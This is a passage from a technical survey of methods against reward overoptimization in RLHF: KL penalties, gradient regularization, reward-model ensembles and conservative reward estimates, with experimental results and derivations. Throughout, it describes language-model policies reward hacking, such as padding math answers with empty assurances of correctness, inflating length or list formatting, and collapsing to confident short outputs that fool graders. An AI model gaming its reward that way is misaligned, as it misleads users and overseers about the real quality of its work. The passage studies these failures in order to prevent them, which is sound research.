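The signs in the table broadly match Rad and colleagues' theory that a KL penalty preserves errors when the grader is informative and prevents collapse when the grader is misleading. But the theory assumes that the grader's mistakes are random, and the policies trained with the judge exploited systematic ones.

### Does it have to be a KL penalty?

A failed run without the penalty shows that training needed some safeguard, but a different one might also have worked. Ackermann and colleagues tested two alternatives to the penalty.

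One of them, which they call reference resets, keeps the penalty but changes what it measures distance from. Every 200 steps or so, the current policy becomes the new reference policy. The formula for the best policy predicts what should happen if training converges between resets. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β).

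This is the best policy for a single round with a penalty weight of β/k. If only the final policy mattered, developers could use a weaker penalty from the start and never reset anything.

The experiments didn't support this. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger reward model provided the gold reward. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also raised the win rates of two other models by 8 and 16 points and made almost no difference to a fourth. No fixed β did as well as resetting. In one comparison, a run with β = 0.3 and resets reached about the same proxy reward as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, but a much higher gold reward. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference policy helped somewhat, but less than resetting.

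The path that training takes therefore matters, as well as where it ends. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that continuing to train after the reward has levelled off moves the policy into regions where small changes to its parameters have little effect on its reward. In their runs, the reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses in such regions. The reset then keeps the policy near them. All of these summarization runs used some penalty, so they don't show whether it was necessary there, but they do show that a penalty can prevent some overoptimization and still be much less effective than the best version of it.

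The other alternative, gradient regularization, drops the KL penalty completely. It maximizes

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is now the average proxy reward alone, and ∇J is its gradient, which is large when a small change in parameters would change the reward a lot. To estimate the new term, one computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in its direction, computes it again, and looks at how much it has changed.

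Gradient regularization is based on the idea that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of proxy reward is likely to produce such pairs, so Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards flatter peaks. Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not. They also point out that the true reward can still be low at a flat peak, in which case gradient regularization could make reward hacking worse.

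Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four mathematics settings. Under the judge, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 67.8% for the larger policy and from 24.2% to 41.0% for the smaller one. Gradient regularization also had the best win rate at all three sizes in the instruction-following experiment. The larger policy trained by the judge thus needed some safeguard, but not necessarily a KL penalty. These experiments didn't combine the two methods, so it is unclear whether a KL penalty adds anything to gradient regularization.

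Ackermann and colleagues also tried a stronger judge with no regularization. It brought the 0.5-billion-parameter policy to about the same accuracy as the weak judge with gradient regularization, and training took a similar amount of time (88 and 84 minutes). Developers may therefore not need a safeguard if they spend their resources on fixing the weakness it protects against.

An experiment on MATH, a collection of competition problems, shows that long training still needs regularization when the reward is rule-based. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 1,000 steps, with and without gradient regularization, and grouped the test problems by how well the policy had done on similar ones before training. After 250 steps, the two runs were almost level, with scores on the hardest group of 15.4% with regularization and 15.2% without it.

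After that, the two runs diverged. The unregularized run fell to 14.3% on the hardest problems and lost between one and three points on the next three groups, while it gained slightly on the easiest group. The regularized run improved on every group and scored 57.6% overall, compared with 54.8%. A team that stopped at step 250 would have seen no reason to regularize. But the experiment didn't test a KL penalty, so it is evidence that some regularizer can matter with a rule-based reward, not that a KL penalty would have helped.

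### Different procedures with the same name

Two teams that say they use a KL penalty may be doing different things. The exact divergence is an average over all possible responses, and there are far too many to enumerate, so software estimates it from samples. Some programs subtract the estimate from the reward, while others add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. These choices change how training updates the parameters.

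Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the forces that different versions exert on a response. The mathematically correct penalty pushes a response's probability back towards the reference policy with a strength of

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

A version that became popular with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, pushes with a strength of

1 − π_ref(y)/π(y).

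The correct strength and the GRPO version nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference policy. But if training has made a response 100 times as likely, the correct strength is 4.6 and the GRPO version gives 0.99. The GRPO version never exceeds 1, however likely the response becomes. If training has made a response 100 times less likely, the correct strength is −4.6 and the GRPO version gives −99.

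This matters for ablations because the popular version is weakest when once-rare responses have become common, which is usually what happens in reward hacking. NVIDIA's researchers used the same estimate in the loss. Ackermann and colleagues also put their penalty in the loss and took the estimate from a public software library. A null result from one version doesn't show that a correct KL penalty would fail. Results from Shah and colleagues suggest the difference is noticeable, since the correct version gave better accuracy in all their comparisons where training was stable.

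Adding the simplest KL estimate, log(π/π_ref), directly to the loss penalizes nothing, because its gradient averages out to zero. The term adds only noise, which Shah and colleagues found could destabilize training. When they instead subtracted GRPO's estimate from the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every weight from 0.05 to 1. Someone who ablates either version might conclude that KL penalties are harmful, when the implementation is at fault.

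Shah and colleagues also found a setting where the penalty helped even though a rule graded the answers. In large training runs, generating responses is slow, so developers often run it alongside the updates, and the policy learns from responses that an older copy of itself wrote. When Shah and colleagues made this lag large, training without a penalty became unstable. With β = 0.005 and either of two sound implementations, training remained stable for both a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. The grading rule was the same kind as before, so the penalty was compensating for unreliable updates rather than an exploitable grader, and an ablation without the lag would have missed this benefit.

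### What NVIDIA's long run does and doesn't isolate

*Scaling Up RL* is the best-known case for keeping a tiny KL penalty through very long training. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, all graded automatically. The penalty coefficient was β = 0.0001, and training took about 16,000 GPU hours. The trained model scored 14.7 percentage points higher on mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles than the starting model.

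The main worry was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are, and in long training it can fall until the policy gives almost the same response every time. This is a problem for GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the responses are all alike, their rewards don't differ, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

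*Scaling Up RL* compares ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty to three remedies for falling entropy. The first is the small KL penalty. The second, from DAPO, gives unlikely words more room to become likely. The third adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a target. Without any remedy, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. All three remedies helped to some degree, and the researchers chose to combine the KL penalty with the DAPO technique.

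This ablation of the penalty reports entropy, not final accuracy. Raising entropy doesn't always help, since one change to the clipping settings in the same report raised it without improving the results. The researchers also didn't repeat the full run without the penalty, which would have been very expensive. Because the technique from DAPO also slowed the collapse, the published comparisons don't show whether the penalty added little to the final scores or was essential late in the run.

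The resets are just as hard to interpret. When the researchers extended the first stage of training, performance on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. A "hard reset" restored progress. It replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but it also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so either change could have caused the recovery. Some later stages also changed the training data, the reward or the permitted response length, which makes their gains even harder to attribute. The penalty was active when performance first dropped, so it was not enough to prevent the drop.

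The researchers explain others' finding that the penalty was unnecessary by saying that the argument for removing it often applies to base models with no training on worked examples. Their own starting model had already learned to write coherent chains of reasoning, so they saw more value in staying close to it. This explanation is plausible, and running the same ablation from both kinds of starting model would test it.

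### Rewards that a model gives itself

A different group started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave it a much worse proxy. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained it to write programs without checking whether they worked. The reward was the model's own confidence, which they measured in four ways:

- self-certainty, or how far its predictions for each next word are from treating all words as equally likely
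- token entropy, which rewards predictions that are less spread out
- trajectory entropy, which rewards responses to which the model itself gives a high probability
- probability disparity, the gap between its two most likely next words.

Confidence was somewhat related to correctness at first, and accuracy rose for a few dozen steps. Then the policies learned to be confident about everything. In the main runs, their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,000 or fewer by step 100. In a control run that tested the programs, responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens.

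Jin and colleagues repeated the training with a KL penalty of weight 0.005. The table shows each run's highest and final accuracy on programming problems.

| Reward | Highest, no penalty | End, no penalty | Highest, with penalty | End, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
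| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

For self-certainty, the run with the penalty scored 3.7 points higher than the run without it, but it ended at step 80 rather than step 200, so the unpenalized policy had much longer to deteriorate. Comparing response lengths at similar steps is fairer. The penalized policy still wrote about 1,460 tokens at step 80, whereas the unpenalized one was below 1,000 by step 90. The penalty had slowed the collapse, but it was already well under way.

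For token entropy, the penalty changed how the policy failed. Responses filled nearly all of the 8,192-token limit without the penalty, but shrank to about 1,000 tokens with it, and final accuracy was slightly lower. Jin and colleagues saw similar delays with a 7-billion-parameter model, again without a substantial gain in final accuracy. They did not try removing or adding the penalty in the control run that used real tests.

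These runs are consistent with the KL penalty delaying overoptimization. If so, its measured benefit depends on when the ablation ends. The runs also tested only one nonzero penalty weight. A much larger weight might have prevented the collapse, but the model would then have learned very little from the reward, which carried little useful information anyway.

### When no weight is enough

A larger β doesn't always solve the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and gaining no true reward. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

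An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1, and that responses with extreme scores are no better than average. Now raise the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to 1%, and leave everything else in proportion. The average proxy reward goes up by about 150. If p is the old probability and q the new one, the divergence is

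q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which comes to only 0.22 nats. Choosing still rarer responses makes the bargain better. Raising the probability of a score above 100 million to 0.01% adds about 15,000 to the average proxy reward and costs 0.0045 nats. True reward doesn't change in either case.

For any β, some policy like this has a gain larger than its penalty. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite. Dymetman's proof avoids the problem by assuming the reward has an upper limit.

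This changes when extreme errors are rare enough. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, the same trick would add roughly one nat of KL divergence for each point of average proxy reward, so for any β well above 1 the penalty would exceed the gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, the best policy reaches ever higher true reward as the penalty weakens. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails.

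The heavy-tail result concerns which policies exist, and training may never find them. Reinforcement learning learns from responses it has sampled, and it is very unlikely to sample one that occurs once in a trillion. It could still reach such a response in steps if milder exploits earned some reward and led to stronger ones. So the result rules out a general guarantee for KL penalties, but it doesn't imply that any particular run will fail.

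Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ~ π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y))² − 1.

Squaring the ratio makes the penalty extremely large when a policy turns a very rare response into a fairly common one. In the example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. They reported that penalties of this kind reduced reward hacking more effectively than KL penalties in four settings, one involving a language model.

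The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let c be the correlation between the two rewards there. If c is positive, then

c·(gain in true reward) ≥ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²)·χ²).

This is because subtracting c times the true reward from the proxy reward leaves a remainder with variance 1 − c² under the reference policy, and no policy can shift the average of a quantity by more than √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. The argument also holds for heavy tails, as long as the variances are finite.

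Because the guarantee covers the worst case, it holds only under weak optimization. Best-of-n sampling has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normally distributed proxy rewards and a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and true reward, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.09 standard deviations at n = 4 and is negative from n = 6 onwards. If the proxy's errors are normal and independent of true reward, the true gain is about 0.58 standard deviations at n = 5 and would reach 1.6 at n = 1,000. A chi-squared penalty strong enough to preserve the guarantee would therefore prevent most of the improvement available from a proxy with mild errors.

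## When does an ensemble of reward models matter?

A reward ensemble combines several reward models' scores so that one model's mistake counts for less, whereas a KL penalty limits how far a policy can move but leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. If all the models in the ensemble overrate the same kind of response, the ensemble will too.

An ablation will show a benefit from the ensemble only if optimization is strong enough to exploit a single reward model's mistakes, and only on responses where the models' mistakes differ.

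### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The way to get several reward models with the least compute is to build a fine-tuning ensemble, in which developers fit copies of one pretrained language model to the same preference data with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. For a pretraining ensemble, developers also pretrain a separate language model for each member, which takes far more compute but makes the members less alike.

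There are four common ways to combine the scores:

- the mean
- the median
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

The table applies these rules to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5·variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
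| Bad, fools one model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 6.0 | 1.36 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.33 |
| Bad, fools three models | 0.2, 0.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 1.88 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Bad, fools all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The mean divides one model's error by five, which isn't enough if the error is large. The median works as long as most members are right. The minimum needs only one member to be right, but it lets one member's low score rule out a good response. If four members gave a response 1.5 and the fifth gave it 0.5, the response would lose to the sound answer under the minimum despite its higher mean. The variance penalty catches errors that make the members' scores differ, but no rule catches an error that they all make.

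Reward models are trained only on differences between scores, so each ensemble member can end up with its own constant added to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't change which response has the highest mean score, but they can change which response the other three rules select. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

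Papers disagree about whether ensembles are practical. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls them impractical for best-of-n sampling, because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, argue that fine-tuning a few copies takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger reward model. Scoring with an ensemble still takes more compute than scoring with one of its members, since five members scoring 1,000 responses per prompt must compute 5,000 scores instead of 1,000.

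### Large gains after heavy optimization

Coste and colleagues were the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. Their main ensemble had five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. They trained it once on correct labels and once with 25% flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

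At n = 12,500, the largest best-of-n sample tested (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy), ensembles improved true reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean reward minus a variance penalty, did not cause overoptimization at any n tested. Optimizing the mean alone did when the labels were noisy.

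Win rates are easier to interpret than percentages of a reward score, because the score has no natural zero. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the gold model scored the minimum's choice higher than a single model's choice on 58.3% of prompts. The mean's choice won on 57.8%, a difference within the variation between single models. The final win rates alone therefore give no reason to prefer the minimum. The mean's failure was that its true reward had already peaked and was falling.

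Coste and colleagues also trained policies for 3,000 steps with PPO and no KL penalty. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or its variance-penalized score gave the highest final true reward and reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty added. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. This is good evidence that a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that some members score too highly.

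A single reward model can also provide this kind of protection. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained several expert sub-networks inside one reward model, then merged them into an ordinary reward model, so scoring took no more compute than usual. They used a similar setup with a small KL penalty. With a single ordinary reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, true reward rose early and then collapsed. Merged models trained with four or six active experts generally did better than four-member ensembles that combined scores using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty.

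Coste and colleagues report percentage gains only for the largest n they tested with best-of-n. The gain must be zero at n = 1, and some of their other results suggest that a short test could miss much of the benefit of an ensemble. With correct labels, they found overoptimization of single reward models hard to observe even at n = 12,500. In PPO with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the advantage of ensembles was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000.

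### Reward models that agree until the responses change

Eisenstein and colleagues published figures for small n. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

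The 25 models scored similarly on held-out data. On TL;DR, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining. Coste and colleagues found something similar: optimizing against the ensemble member with the highest validation loss didn't cause overoptimization, while optimizing against some members with lower losses did. Tests on held-out preferences therefore can't show whether a single reward model is safe to optimize.

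One of the largest TL;DR reward models chose the best of n summaries. The next table shows how much higher that summary scored than a single random summary, both under the model that chose it and under models with different pretraining.

| Summaries per prompt | Gain according to the choosing model | Gain according to other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
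| 16 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 0.53 |

About 76% of the gain also appeared in the other models' scores at every n. One would expect a constant share if the errors unique to each model were ordinary noise, without the extreme errors that make true reward fall.

This allows a rough estimate of an ensemble's value at small n. Suppose that whatever the models agree on is true, and that everything follows a normal distribution. Averaging five models reduces the variance of the noise to a fifth, which raises the true gain by a factor of

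√(1 / (0.76 + 0.24/5)) ≈ 1.11.

An 11% improvement amounts to 0.05 points at n = 2 and 0.19 points at n = 64. The ensemble helps even at n = 2, but the benefit there is too small for most experiments to detect.

The measured benefit at n = 64 was also modest. The evaluator, a larger reward model, rated summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model above the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble, both using the mean of their members' scores. If a safeguard must add five points to count as load-bearing, neither ensemble qualifies here. Separating 85.3% from 87.3% by two standard errors would take about 2,500 prompts in each of two independent samples, though comparing the methods on the same prompts could require fewer.

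The choice of combining rule made little difference in these tests. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally the weakest. Coste and colleagues got different results with noisy labels, but they searched through up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues searched through at most 64.

### The same ensemble at different strengths of optimization

Reinforcement learning applied much more optimization pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps and varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so they could compare the effect of removing the ensemble at several levels of pressure. The table shows results on the assistant task for a single reward model and for a pretraining ensemble that used the mean of its members' rewards. The evaluator's score stands in for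 true reward.

| β | Single model, 220 million | Ensemble, 220 million | Effect, 220 million | Effect, 770 million | Effect, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | +0.72 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | +1.57 | +0.78 | +0.23 |

At β = 0.3 the ensemble looks useless at every size. If a margin of 0.2 points counts as helping, it starts to help between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 for the two smaller sizes, and between β = 0.05 and β = 0.025 for the largest. The smallest ensemble was eventually overoptimized too, as its true reward fell from 1.75 to 1.22 when β was halved.

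The ensemble mattered less for larger reward models in this experiment, but that isn't a general rule. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests with noisy labels, the mean of five models beat single models on 57.7% of prompts when each model had 7 million parameters and on 72.3% when each had 1.3 billion.

The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on that data. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles, but showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The scores in the table may therefore be too favourable to both methods.

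### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for reward hacks that ensembles didn't stop. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were in list format. After training, the policy trained with the ensemble used list format in about 50% of its responses, as did those trained with three of its five members. On TL;DR, the policy trained with the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

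Removing the ensemble would have little effect on these behaviours, however strong the optimization. This null result is informative because the policies trained without the ensemble clearly failed.

Members of an ensemble can make the same error because the training data contain very little information about unusual responses. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 100 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models might learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per hundred words. Their scores for a 100-word answer would be close together, and all five would fit the data well. For a rambling answer of 1,000 words, they would add 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points. These scores are further apart, but all five models still rate the rambling answer above the shorter ones.

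All four combining rules do too. The rambling answer scores 10 under the mean and the median, 8 under the minimum, and 9 under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5. In this invented example, the variance penalty would stop rewarding extra length only at 5,000 words, and the minimum would never stop rewarding it. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data, where optimization can take a policy.

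Using models from different families doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics by asking AI judges whether its answers were correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability a judge gave to "Yes". When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer training, the policy learned to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were right, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

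Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long run using the average score from four judges (the policy itself and frozen models from three other families). The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted. A small amount of outside information worked better. When they gave a single judge the correct answers to only 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

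### How much is another reward model worth?

If the reward models' errors were independent, adding more models to the ensemble would always help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers the best possible policy under a KL penalty. It proves that when m reward models are averaged, the gap between this policy's true reward and what a perfect reward model would achieve shrinks at a rate of 1/√m. The proof assumes that the errors average to zero across training runs, which rules out any error that all the models share.

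Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, allow for shared errors. In the simplest version of their model, the score from member j for response y is

r_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y),

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all members share, and u_j is an error of that member alone. Averaging reduces the private errors but leaves c untouched. If each member's total error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of m members has variance

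v = σ²·(1/m + (m − 1)·ρ/m).

This is the variance that m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ) independent members would have. That effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members there are.

Best-of-n sampling makes the remaining error matter more, because it favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen response's score overstates its quality by no more than

√(2·v·log n)

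on average. They assume that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For any t > 0, the expected value of e^(t·error) is then at most e^(t²·v/2) for each response. Adding these up over n responses shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/t + t·v/2, and choosing the best t gives the formula. The chosen response can also be worse than the best of the n, but on average by no more than twice this bound.

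For realistic values of ρ, we can use *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often AI judges made the same mistakes when choosing between two responses. In the main group of ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each, errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These correlations come from right-or-wrong verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to errors in continuous scores. The table puts them into Afrin and Shihab's formulas with σ = 1.

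| Members | Effective number, ρ = 0.21 | Effective number, ρ = 0.56 | Limit on overstatement at n = 1,000, ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.89 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.78 |

With a correlation of 0.56, going from three members to an unlimited number lowers the limit by only 0.34. Increasing n from 1,000 to about 6,100 would cancel that improvement.

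Another member may add nothing at all if it is less accurate. Suppose the first reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the second's have a standard deviation of 1.3, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The variance of their average error is

(1 + 2·0.5·1.3 + 1.3²) / 4 ≈ 1.00,

the same as for the first model alone. If the correlation were any higher, a plain average would be worse than leaving the second model out. Giving the better model more weight could still extract some benefit.

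*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise shows that when models vote instead of giving scores, adding equally correlated models doesn't necessarily reduce the error rate to zero.

It is hard to predict which models will make different errors. Changing only the training seed seems to help little. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three of Google's Gemini models were.

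Frontier and openly available judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five open ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Adding weaker judges for diversity can therefore reduce accuracy.

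The members' scores alone can't show how large the shared error is. If part of c were actually part of the true quality q, neither the scores nor the disagreements between members would change. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the members are all correct or all wrong in the same way. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models and found that four models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5. This figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four.

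A test on grade-school mathematics with known answers avoided this problem. For each math problem, five reward models scored 32 answers from a weak model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Choosing the answer with the highest average score solved 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models did on average. Picking a correct answer whenever the 32 included one would have solved about 37%. No other tested rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the average.

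### The range in which an ensemble visibly helps

An ensemble's benefit becomes visible once the errors unique to a single model lower true reward by more than the experiment's margin. On TL;DR, with a margin of five points, 64 responses per prompt were not quite enough to show a benefit. On the assistant task, the benefit did not reach 0.2 points at any size until β fell below 0.1.

Afrin and Shihab's formula puts no upper end on this range, because the gap between the limits for one model and for an ensemble keeps growing with √(log n). But their assumption rules out the extreme errors that strong optimization can find. Once a policy finds an extreme error that every member shares, the ensemble's advantage can disappear, as it did with the four judges of mathematics. On the assistant task, the effect for the largest reward models was still growing at β = 0.01, the smallest weight tested,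 where it reached +0.41.

An ensemble's benefit can appear earlier in optimization and last longer when its members differ more, as they do in a pretraining ensemble. On TL;DR with 64 responses and the largest models, the pretraining ensemble gained 4.7 points over a single model, compared with 2.0 for the fine-tuning ensemble. On the assistant task with the smallest models and β = 0.025, true reward was −0.35 with a single model, 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. A team that tested only the fine-tuning ensemble there would see severe overoptimization and might wrongly conclude that ensembles can't withstand such strong optimization.

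## When does a conservative reward estimate matter?

A conservative reward estimate lowers a response's score where the reward model is uncertain. The variance penalty does this with an ensemble, but developers can also measure uncertainty with a single reward model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a simple example of why a conservative reward estimate can help. Ordinary optimization picks a response that scores slightly higher than another, even though its score is much less certain.

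The idea of a conservative estimate comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. An agent that can try new actions benefits from adding a bonus to the estimated value of unfamiliar ones, because the bonus leads it to try them and it can then correct any estimate that was too high. An offline agent can't make that correction, so *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) subtracts the bonus instead. Training a policy against a fixed reward model is similar, because the policy's responses change but the reward model gets no new judgements.

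### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the deduction by imagining an adversary. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for one response. With five reward models, each of their scores has a probability of one fifth. The adversary can replace p with any distribution q to make the expected reward lower, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them. The conservative reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

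min over q of E_q[r] + β·KL(q ‖ p).

The solution works like the one for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary's total is then equal to

−β·log Z + β·KL(q ‖ q*).

Only the last term depends on q, and its minimum is zero, at q = q*. The conservative reward is therefore

−β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is large, the adversary can change very little and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β), and exactly that if p is a normal distribution. Three of the rules for combining an ensemble's scores are therefore special cases or approximations of this formula.

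Suppose five reward models score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all five score response B at 1.2. A has the higher mean, 1.4, but its scores have a variance of 1.44. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, as does the table. The table shows the odds of getting A rather than B from the best policy when the two are equally likely under the reference policy.

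| β | A's conservative reward | Mean − variance/(2β) | Odds of A, using the mean | Odds of A, using the conservative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 4.1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 | 7.39 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The order of A and B flips near β = 4.1. An ablation at β = 10 would compare odds of 1.01 with odds of 1.02 and detect no effect. At β = 0.1, the same ablation would compare a policy that almost never produces A with one that usually does. The contrast is this sharp because β sets both the size of the deduction and how strongly differences in reward change the policy. The effect on the logarithm of the odds is about variance/(2β²), so halving β quadruples it.

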